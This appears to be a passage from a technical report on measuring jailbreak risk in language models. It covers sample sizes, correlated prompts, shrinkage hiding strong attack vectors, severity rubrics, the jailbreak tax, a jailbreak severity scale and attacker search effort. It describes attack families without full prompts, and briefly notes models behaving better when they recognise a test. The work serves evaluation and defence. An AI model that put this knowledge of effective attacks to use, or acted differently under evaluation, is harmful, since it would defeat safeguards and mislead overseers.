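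$$\Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}$$

The failure itself is 1/*r* times as likely at the higher rate, and the other *n* − 1 safe answers count in the opposite direction. Write *x* for *np*(1 − *r*). On a logarithmic scale, a clean test moves the odds by about −*x* and a single failure moves them by about ln(1/*r*) − *x*. The two are equally strong when *x* is half of ln(1/*r*), which gives the crossing point

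$$p^{\times}\approx\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

With 520 requests and a lower rate that is half the higher one (*r* = 0.5), finding one failure changes the odds more than finding none if the higher rate is below 0.13%, or about 1 in 750. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, one failure nearly doubles its odds, while finding none lowers them by only about 0.3%.

Above the crossing point, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure. At twice the crossing rate, one failure favours neither rate. Beyond that, it favours the lower one, because the higher rate predicts more failures. At a rate of 1%, for example, 520 requests should produce about five failures, so finding only one is mildly reassuring. Kaur calculates that a clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure at this rate, but both results favour the lower rate, so the figure doesn't mean that a clean test can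 cancel out a failure.

A confirmed failure also proves that the model can give the unsafe answer, which no clean test can rule out. If one such answer would be enough to cause serious harm, whether the model can give it may matter more than how often it does. Kaur treats these two questions separately and warns that comparing their likelihood ratios would greatly exaggerate the value of a failure.

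### What the sample sizes assume

Kaur takes only the size of each benchmark from the benchmark and assumes the failure rates, based on a small number of published estimates. "Adequate" therefore means adequate if the failure rate is around 1%. The failure rate depends heavily on the attack. At the rates FAR.AI found for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an evaluator would need about 1,000 direct requests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only one or two requests with the supplied opening.

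The number of requests needed also depends heavily on *r*. With a 1% failure rate and a target of a tenfold change in the odds, Kaur's *r* of 0.5 requires 458 requests. Comparing against a model that never fails (*r* = 0) takes 230, while comparing against one whose failure rate is only a tenth lower (*r* = 0.9) takes 2,281.

Stronger attacks can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attack campaign would break an unacceptably weak model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unacceptably weak fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 requests with no unsafe output at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would instead break an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure cuts those odds by only a third. So a high attack success rate alone doesn't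 make a clean result informative.

To use this method, an evaluator needs a reference model known to have the weakness, so that they can measure how often the campaign finds it. They also have to count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last response. The calculation will still be too favourable if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better as a result.

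### Requests that resemble each other

Benchmark writers often produce many requests from a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would. With *m* versions of each template and a correlation *ρ* between their results, the usual correction gives an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

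If a test uses 25 versions of each of 20 templates, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the sample size is divided by 3.4, so the 500 requests count as about 147 independent ones. If none of them produces an unsafe output, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the unsafe output rate, rather than 0.6%.

This adjustment is rough because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. In this example, that model gives a bound of 1.2%. If all 25 versions of a template always got the same result, there would be only 20 independent trials and the bound would be 13.9%.

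A test with no unsafe outputs can't show which of these cases applies, because the correlation can't be estimated when every result is the same. The evaluator has to estimate it from earlier tests that found failures, or report the bound for several plausible values of the correlation.

Real attack prompts overlap in meaning. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) studied four sets of prompts from Garak, a tool for probing language models. It grouped prompts with similar meanings and estimated the number of groups from the data. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

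The correction also changed the attack success rates. On one set, the ordinary averages were 31% for Mamba-2.8B and 21% for Pythia-2.8B, which makes Pythia look much safer. The corrected averages were 26% and 24%. When people assigned the groups by hand, the order reversed, with 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia. Part of the change comes from weighting each group equally, which measures something different from an average over prompts. Both models are small and have no safety training, so the exact figures may not apply to refusals.

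### The Claude 2 example

Repeated responses to the same prompt are another kind of cluster. Kaur discusses an example from Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the total was between 4 and 20, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per response is needed to estimate how many harmful responses users will receive, while the rate per prompt shows how many prompts can get past the model's training in five tries. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives the rate per response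 only if each of the four prompts produced exactly one harmful response, and it does not give the rate per prompt.

Such gaps in reporting seem common. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4o mini 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and kept the results for each prompt separate. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time, but the analysis gave a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. Kher and colleagues conclude that an attacker could get a harmful answer to that prompt on almost every try. This goes slightly too far, since they measured only refusals, and a response that isn't a refusal can still be harmless.

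### Many attack vectors, few requests each

Evaluators often split a limited budget across many attack vectors, which makes chance differences look like strong and weak points. In a test of 30 vectors with 20 requests each, where every vector has a true success rate of 5%, about 11 vectors would be expected to produce no unsafe answers. There is also a 90% chance that at least one vector would produce three or more, an observed rate of at least 15%. A report that singled out that vector would overstate its success rate by a factor of at least three.

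The vectors that produced no unsafe answers could be much more effective than they look. For zero unsafe answers in 20 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 13.9%. An attack that works 10% of the time would produce no unsafe answers in 20 attempts about one time in eight.

If all 30 vectors are clean, the evaluator can apply the 13.9% bound to every one of them without correcting for the number of vectors, because if even one had a rate above 13.9%, the chance of all 30 being clean would be below 5%. But if only some are clean and the evaluator picks those out afterwards, the evaluator can no longer rely on their separate bounds all holding at once. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 30, which raises the bound for each clean vector to 27%.

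The same issue arises when researchers compare many defences. Pratap and colleagues tested five defences against single-message attacks on six models. In 11 of the 30 combinations, the attack success rate was higher with the defence than without it. The largest increase was from 24% to 38%, on Microsoft's Phi-4. An ordinary test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, but 30 independent tests would produce about one p-value that low even if no defence had any effect. Four of the models had an attack success rate of zero without a defence, so their rates could only stay the same or rise. Pratap and colleagues present the count of 11 as descriptive and don't adjust for the number of comparisons, so it is weak evidence that defences often raise attack success rates.

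### Shrinking noisy estimates

Another way to handle many small samples is a hierarchical model, which treats the vectors' true success rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the results together. Each vector's estimate shrinks towards the overall mean, and shrinks more when the vector has less data. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend such models for tests with fewer than about 20 results per group. They argue that no separate correction for multiple comparisons is needed, because one model estimates all the rates at once.

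*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) gives the basic formula. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the observed result for group *i* and *μ* is the overall mean, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i = w\,x_i+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

Here σ<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance of the true rates between groups and σ<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup> is the sampling variance within one group. When the samples are small, σ<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup> is large, so the weight *w* on the group's own result is low. Shrinkage reduces the average squared error from σ<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup> to *w*σ<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>, which is half as large if the two variances are equal.

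A beta distribution does the same for counts of unsafe answers. In the example with 30 vectors, the evaluator could start from a distribution equivalent to 20 earlier requests with one unsafe answer, which has a mean of 5%. A vector with three unsafe answers in 20 then has an estimated rate of (3 + 1)/(20 + 20), or 10%, instead of 15%, and a vector with none has 2.5% instead of zero. Both estimates are closer to the true rate of 5%.

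### When shrinkage hides a weakness

Shrinkage reduces the average error over all vectors, but it can increase the error for an unusual one. If a vector's true rate is a distance *d* from the mean, its expected squared error after shrinkage is *w*<sup>2</sup>σ<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup> + (1 − *w*)<sup>2</sup>*d*<sup>2</sup>. This is worse than the unadjusted estimate when

$$d>\sigma_n\sqrt{\frac{1+w}{1-w}}$$

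In the example, shrinkage makes the estimate worse, on average, for any vector with a true success rate above about 21%. Those are the most important vectors for a safety test to find. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) lists reduced sensitivity to outliers as a benefit of sharing information between groups. This helps when outliers are mostly noise, but when one jailbreak works far better than the others, the difference may be real.

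Model A, from the earlier example, was mostly robust, but its tenth vector succeeded on 60% of requests. A test of 20 requests with that vector would typically produce 12 unsafe answers. The table compares this result under the beta distribution just described and under a mixture that adds a 10% chance that a vector's rate is anywhere between 0 and 100%.

| Unsafe answers in 20 | Observed rate | Estimate from the single distribution | Estimate from the mixture |
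|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| 12 | 60% | 32.5% | 59% |

The single distribution gives almost no probability to a 60% success rate, so it nearly halves the estimate for the tenth vector, to a value below the Clopper-Pearson interval of 36% to 81%. The mixture still shrinks the small differences, which are probably noise, but leaves the large one almost unchanged. A full hierarchical model would also widen its distribution somewhat in response to the outlier, but with 30 vectors one outlier may not widen it enough.

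Pooling results is most reasonable across attacks that work the same way, such as several versions of one role-play attack. There is less reason to let 29 failed role-play attacks lower the estimated success rate of an encoding attack that exploits a different gap in the model's training. Evaluators who report shrunken estimates should therefore also publish the raw counts.

The most direct way to check a suspicious vector is to test it again with new requests. This removes the selection effect, as long as the evaluator leaves the original results out of the new estimate. With 200 new requests, a vector with a true rate of 5% would produce about 10 unsafe answers and one with a rate of 15% would produce about 30, so the evaluator would be unlikely to confuse them.

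Evaluators can also use earlier results to direct new tests to the doubtful cases, as Kher and colleagues did when choosing which prompt to send next. On JailbreakBench, this did not reduce the number of responses needed to count the prompts that the model refused more than 95% of the time, since most prompts were close to that threshold or above it. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the method needed 54% to 84% fewer responses than testing every prompt equally, because it stopped testing the clear cases after a few tries.

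## How harmful successful jailbreaks are, when there are few to judge

An unsafe answer can be anything from an insult to working instructions for a weapon, and both count equally toward the failure rate. To measure severity (how harmful an unsafe answer is), an evaluator has to score the answers. A well-defended model may give only a few unsafe answers, so their average severity can be very uncertain even when the evaluator knows the failure rate fairly well.

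### Offensive answers and useful ones

A toxicity classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1, usually an estimate of the chance that a reader would find it rude or offensive. This estimate doesn't measure how much harm the text could do. A polite, accurate explanation of how to make a nerve agent might score 0.05, while a string of insults might score 0.9.

Toxicity is a reasonable measure when the text itself does the harm, as in harassment or hate speech. When someone asks for dangerous instructions, the harm depends on what they can do with the answer, so an evaluator needs a measure of usefulness. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the StrongREJECT rubric for this purpose. It combines the judge's three ratings into one score:

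$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

*Refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The other two ratings go from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to 0–1. An answer rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer rated 1 on both.

To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses, most of them to jailbreaks, and converted the ratings to a 0–1 scale. They treated the median rating as correct and compared several automatic judges with it.

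| Automatic judge | Average difference from human score | Average error on responses people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.37 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.20 |

The moderation filter, which looks for objectionable language, was the best judge at recognising harmless responses. But its average error on harmful ones was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it must have missed most of them. An evaluator who relied on it would conclude that most successful jailbreaks do no harm.

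StrongREJECT doesn't measure how harmful the subject of a response is, so an advertisement that turns away gay customers can score as high as instructions for a bomb if both are equally specific and convincing. A convincing answer can also be wrong, and a general language model used as the grader may miss the error. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the responses easy to check and safe to publish, but a perfect score on these requests is no evidence that the model gives an attacker more than a search engine would.

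Experts can judge whether an answer is correct and whether it adds to what is already public. For *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of national security and public safety risks, experts supplied some of this judgement in advance by writing 500 adversarial prompts, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14.09 out of 100. Fixed questions make grading more consistent, but they can miss a dangerous detail that nobody expected. An average of 14 could also come from either a few very dangerous responses or many slightly dangerous ones.

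Experts who read responses freely can catch unexpected details, but they are expensive, disagree with each other, and usually can't test whether a procedure would work.

### Human ratings of four models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) collected one of the larger sets of human severity ratings in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. Twenty-six red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts combined text with an image. Four models answered every prompt, and 17 annotators rated the 2,904 responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them.

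The study gives the number of ratings at each level. From these, one can calculate how severe the harmful ratings were for each model.

| Model | Ratings above 1 | Share of those at 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 30% |

The models that failed more often also failed more severely, but models with similar failure rates could still differ greatly in severity. On prompts with images, 8.4% of GPT-4o's ratings and 7.0% of Claude's were harmful (above 1). Among these harmful ratings, 41% of GPT-4o's were at level 4 or 5, compared with 18% of Claude's.

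These are percentages of ratings, and each response received about 16 ratings. Ford and colleagues define attack success as a share of prompts, but their published success rates match the shares of ratings in the table. The difference matters for severity because if 15 people considered a response harmless and one considered it mildly harmful, that one mild rating is counted in the harmful group.

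Mistaken ratings of harm affect the safest model most, because it has the most harmless responses. Suppose annotators mistakenly give 2% of harmless responses a rating of 2. Removing those mistakes would raise Claude's share of severe ratings from 30% to about 37%, but Pixtral's only from 60% to 61%. Claude would still have the lowest share, but by a smaller margin.

Annotators agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. For Claude, alpha was only 0.53. Ford and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether a harmless response was a full refusal, which accounted for more than half of the disagreements. For Pixtral, more than a fifth of the disagreements were between "very" and "extremely" harmful, at the top of the scale. An evaluator with eight unsafe responses and one rater should therefore expect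 some of the severe ratings to change if a second person rated the responses.

### Whether reasoning makes successful jailbreaks worse

A training method can lower the failure rate and make the remaining failures more harmful. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, examine this possibility for models that reason before answering. They define the harmfulness of a text as a sum over its topics, in which *f* is how harmful topic *P<sub>k</sub>* is and *h* is how much detail the text gives about it:

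$$H(T)=\sum_{k} f(P_k)\,h(P_k)$$

Expected harm is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds multiplied by the average harmfulness of a successful answer. Under one attack that uses nested fiction, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 responded to 59.2% of harmful requests, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o, which answers immediately. If every response were harmful, o1's would have to be about 17% more harmful on average for the two models' expected harm to be equal.

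Lu and colleagues argue that reasoning reduces the first factor and increases the second. Their proof assumes that each step of reasoning adds detail or leaves it unchanged, so only their measurements can show whether this happens in practice. They attacked three pairs of models with a multi-turn jailbreak that got each model to respond to at least 94% of requests. Judges then compared each pair's answers to the same request and chose the more harmful and specific one. A ratio above 1 means they chose the reasoning model's answer more often, with draws split equally.

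| Reasoning model and counterpart | Human judges | Three language models as judges | Average harm score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.12 to 1.46 | 4.57 and 4.75 |
| QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B | 1.06 | 0.77 to 1.11 | 4.19 and 4.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | 1.01 to 1.67 | 4.58 and 4.74 |

Human judges rated o1's answer as more harmful in about 63% of comparisons. Five volunteers judged 30 pairs each, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. For QwQ the share was 51%, which is no evidence of a difference. QwQ also partly refused many requests, which made its answers less harmful on average.

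The result is reversed in the last column, where GPT-4 scored every response separately on a five-point scale. All three reasoning models had lower averages than their counterparts. The two methods probably gave different results because most responses had the top score. Two harmful answers can both score 5 even if one is more detailed, and a judge who sees both can notice that difference.

A third measure differed even more sharply from the human judgments. A model trained to rate safety scored o1's answer as safer than GPT-4o's about nine times as often as the reverse, while people who looked for specific, usable instructions found o1's answers more useful to an attacker.

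Lu and colleagues also compared ordinary models' answers with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. This should test the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, which differ in other ways too. But the paper's text and figure caption give opposite interpretations of the resulting ratios, so it isn't clear which answers were more harmful. The human comparison of o1 and GPT-4o is therefore the paper's best evidence that reasoning can make a successful jailbreak more harmful, and it covers only one pair of models and one attack.

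### The jailbreak tax

Some jailbreaks get past a model's safety training but make its answers worse. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, the full answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. To test whether jailbreaks themselves reduce quality, they had to separate a model's ability to answer from its willingness.

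Two experiments tested whether 37 jailbreaks made models' answers worse. The first applied the jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse, so any drop in the StrongREJECT score had to come from less useful answers. The second applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and measured how many GPT-4o got right. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers.

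Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). A large tax makes a high attack success rate less worrying, because many of the successes are of little use to an attacker. Encodings are an obvious source of the tax, since a model that has to decode a cipher while answering a chemistry question may do both badly.

The tax seems to be disappearing as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the study of 28 jailbreaks mentioned earlier, found almost no tax in newer models. FAR.AI's result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which kept almost all of its ability when jailbroken, is consistent with this.

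Severity figures from older models are therefore a poor guide to current ones. Suppose a new model answers half as many jailbroken requests as its predecessor, but the average quality of those answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The attack success rate falls by 50%, but the average usefulness per attempt rises by about 12%.

### Eight successes in 500 attempts

Suppose an evaluator makes 500 jailbreak attempts on a model, which refuses 492 of them. The other eight responses are unsafe, and a classifier gives them toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation *s* is 0.27. The usual 95% interval for a mean uses the *t* distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in *s*:

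$$\bar x \pm t_{7}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=0.25\pm 2.36\times\frac{0.274}{\sqrt 8}\approx 0.02\text{ to }0.48$$

The interval covers almost half the scale, so the evaluator could not tell whether the typical unsafe answer is almost inoffensive or fairly abusive. The mean is also not a typical score, since only two of the eight scores are above it and the median is 0.175.

Even this wide interval is probably too optimistic. The method assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their mean to be. Neither condition holds here, because there are only eight scores, with seven bunched near zero and one at 0.90. That one response contributes 45% of the total and 80% of the squared deviations. Without it, the mean would be 0.16 and the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.23, which excludes the mean of all eight.

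A sample with no high scores therefore gives both a low mean and a narrow interval. Suppose that 90% of unsafe answers score 0.15 and 10% score 0.90, for a true mean of 0.225. A sample of eight has a 43% chance of containing only scores of 0.15, in which case the interval shrinks to a single point at 0.15 and misses the true mean. An interval that should contain the true mean 95% of the time then does so only about 57% of the time.

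Some intervals need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires only that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1. With eight scores it gives a half-width of 0.48, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.73, which is valid but excludes very little.

The same 43% applies to severe answers on any scale. If one successful jailbreak in ten produces a severe answer, the chance that eight successes include none is

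$$0.9^8\approx 0.43$$

An evaluator would need 29 successes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a success rate of 1.6%, that would take about 1,800 attempts.

More attempts would not fix a score that measures harm poorly. The response that scored 0.90 might be an abusive rant with no practical use, and the one that scored 0.05 might be a polite and correct recipe for a poison. With only eight responses, an expert could read them all in an afternoon and judge how harmful each one is.

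### Why a safer model can have a higher mean

The average severity of two models' unsafe answers is also hard to compare, because the models usually fail on different requests. Suppose models C and D receive the same 500 requests, some for abusive text and others for dangerous instructions. Each answer that gives abusive text has a toxicity score of 0.8, while each answer that gives dangerous instructions scores 0.1 because its prose is neutral.

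Model C gives eight unsafe answers, of which six are abusive and two contain dangerous instructions. Model D gives the same eight and also gives dangerous instructions in response to 72 other requests.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 8 | 80 |
| Mean toxicity of unsafe answers | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Mean toxicity over all 500 attempts, refusals scored 0 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
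| Mean toxicity on the eight requests both answered | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Highest toxicity | 0.8 | 0.8 |

D gives every unsafe answer that C gives and 72 more, but the mean toxicity of its unsafe answers is only a quarter of C's because the extra answers are polite.

In general, let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that request *i* gets an unsafe answer and *s<sub>i</sub>* the average severity of such answers. Over many attempts, the mean severity of the successes approaches

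$$\bar s=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Each request counts toward the mean in proportion to how often the model fails on it. Two models with identical *s<sub>i</sub>* can therefore have different means only because their *p<sub>i</sub>* differ. A larger sample makes this worse in one respect, since it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

The average severity of successful jailbreaks can rise even as a model becomes safer, if safety training removes the mild failures first, and it falls if training removes the severe ones first. An evaluator who sees only this average can't tell whether any single kind of answer has become more or less harmful.

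### Reporting a small number of successes

The simplest remedy is to score every attempt and count a refusal as zero, as StrongREJECT does. This ranks C and D correctly. The mean score equals the success rate multiplied by the mean severity of the successes, so it estimates expected harm per attempt. In the example with eight successes, it is 0.004, with a *t* interval from about zero to 0.008. But one answer with a score of 1.0 counts the same as twenty with a score of 0.05, although the single answer may be the only one that matters. A mean of 0.004 also looks reassuring even if the model has given someone a working recipe.

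Comparing two models' answers to the same requests removes the selection effect. For C and D, this comparison correctly shows that their answers are equally toxic when both fail. But it leaves out the 72 requests on which only D failed, so the evaluator has to report those separately. If two well-defended models fail eight times each on different requests, they have no shared failures to compare. Lu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using an attack that got both models to respond to nearly every request.

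With only eight successes, an evaluator can also list them all, with each one's score, subject and expert assessment. This requires no assumptions about how the scores are distributed. The highest score is worth reporting separately when a single answer could cause serious harm, but it tends to rise with the number of successes. If one unsafe answer in ten is severe, a sample of eight includes a severe one 57% of the time and a sample of 80 almost always does, so a low maximum from a small test is weak evidence that severe answers are rare.

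Selecting the highest score tends to favor responses that the judge mistakenly scored too high. On GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak in Souly and colleagues' test averaged 0.74. When they took the highest score among the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average rose to 0.95. Much of that increase is probably real, since different jailbreaks work on different requests, but taking the maximum of 37 imperfect scores would raise the average even if all the jailbreaks were equally good.

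If the evaluator can run more tests, repeating the requests that have already produced unsafe answers is a good use of them. Repeating each of the eight requests 100 times would show whether the response that scored 0.90 was a fluke or whether that request regularly gets a severe answer. But the new responses wouldn't show how severe an unsafe answer to one of the other 492 requests would be, and adding them to the original average would give the eight requests far too much weight.

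A prior based on earlier tests can steady an estimate from so few cases. Suppose the evaluator calls any score above 0.5 severe, and one of the eight successes (12.5%) meets that threshold. If earlier tests of similar models are given the weight of 20 successes, two of them severe, the combined estimate is (1 + 2)/(8 + 20), or about 11%. A prior that treats every possible share as equally likely gives (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 20%. Because the choice of prior can nearly double the estimate, the report should state the prior next to the raw counts. Evidence from older models may also reflect a jailbreak tax that differs from the new model's.

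Another option is to publish no average at all. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) did this for some detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page for a model to follow. When a detector missed fewer than ten attacks, Biswas withheld both the average severity and its interval, "so that no severity figure rests on too few events". "Severity" here means how confident the detector was that a missed attack was harmless, not how much damage an answer could do, but the same reporting rule could apply equally well to jailbreaks.

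The example with eight successes would fall just below that limit. Ten is a convention, though, and the right minimum depends on how much the scores vary. Biswas's averages all lay between 0.99 and 1.00, so ten cases may have been plenty. With a standard deviation of 0.27, as in the example, an evaluator would need about 30 successes to estimate the mean to within 0.1. With ten successes, the evaluator would still have a 35% chance of missing a kind of severe answer that makes up a tenth of all successes. A sensible version of the rule would withhold the average but still publish the cases.

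### Rating single jailbreaks

Computer security specialists score the severity of each software flaw separately under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rather than averaging across flaws, and organisations use the scores to decide what to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, proposed a similar system for jailbreaks. It grades a jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gains, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

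These criteria closely resemble those in a draft from Anthropic. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic called for a shared industry framework on 30 June, when it re-released Claude Fable 5 after a suspension under export controls. The draft was public by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it.

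The draft covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Raters score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores.

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes the attacker further beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill |
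| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

Capability gain comes first, and a jailbreak with none is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The definition also covers quality, so the gain is smaller if a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work. StrongREJECT's specificity and convincingness scores are meant to measure something similar, but Anthropic compares the answer with what attackers could already do.

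Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how much that comparison matters. Log4Shell, a critical flaw in very widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but one that leads a model to find it today gets CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. The model's answer is the same in both cases, so a classifier that sees only the text could not tell them apart.

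The total is a minimum. Raters can raise the level when the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. They can also raise it for a single output that is severe enough, such as a new critical flaw in common software, even if the technique is narrow or works only occasionally. A jailbreak that succeeds once in 500 attempts could therefore get the highest rating.

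A single severe jailbreak would barely change an average over attempts. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 125 at CJS-1. Suppose testers find nine jailbreaks at CJS-1 and one at CJS-4. The average level is 1.3, which makes the problems look minor, even though the one critical jailbreak accounts for about 93% of the total seriousness.

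Rating a single jailbreak also requires no minimum sample. A developer who learns of one confirmed CJS-4 jailbreak can start work on it immediately, without knowing whether it succeeds on 0.1% or 10% of attempts. Success rates are still needed because the rating doesn't show how often users get unsafe answers, and a model with no rated jailbreaks may have had fewer people looking for them.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Developers have an interest in a low score, and outside researchers may have an interest in a high one. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, whose authors include FAR.AI's leader Adam Gleave, reports that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends that the US government collect reports of new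 jailbreaks centrally, assess how severe each one is and match its response to the result (CNAS, 2026). A government assessor would have less commercial interest in the score, but would still need the developer's help to learn what the model can do without its safeguards.

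## How much effort it takes an attacker to break a model

Some evaluators measure how much time or money an attacker needs to find a jailbreak. They search for one as a real adversary would and record how much of each they use. A severity rating doesn't measure this effort because it describes a jailbreak that somebody has already found. A success rate on fixed prompts doesn't either, because the evaluator chose the attacks in advance.

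### Search once, then reuse

An attacker who wants many answers pays for the search only once. If finding a reliable jailbreak costs *S* and each request costs *c*, then *n* answers cost about

$$S + nc$$

If an attacker spends $100 searching for an attack that works and then uses it to get 1,000 answers, the search adds only ten cents to the cost of each answer. Model A in the earlier example was weak against one vector in ten. It has a good average refusal rate but a low search cost, because the attacker stops searching at the tenth vector and keeps using it. The fixed opening in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* is an extreme case, since anyone who has the text can skip the search.

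The effort needed to break a model matters most for universal jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes these as recipes that consistently get harmful, accurate information out of a model, so that a user can carry out a process that takes many exchanges. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes such a recipe from a one-off case in which a model says something toxic. If a weapons project needs answers to 20 different questions, a jailbreak that works on 5% of them would get one answer on average, which could embarrass the model's developer but wouldn't be enough for the project. A jailbreak that works on 75% would get 15 on average, and the attacker could reword the remaining questions and try again.

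If one model refuses, attackers will probably try others, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues. The effort they need is therefore that of breaking whichever model is easiest to break among those capable enough for the job.

### FAR.AI's search

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) ranked four companies' flagship models by how much effort it took to find a successful attack. It tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their commercial interfaces, with any filters the companies had added.

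The attacker in this test has ordinary access to a model, FAR.AI's software and a stock of jailbreak techniques, most of them public. The software sends a fixed message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and never adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks work better against strong defences but would have cost too much to run at this scale. FAR.AI's leader says that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

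Timm and colleagues split the techniques into 67 building blocks, including role play, encodings and false claims of authority. These combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500.

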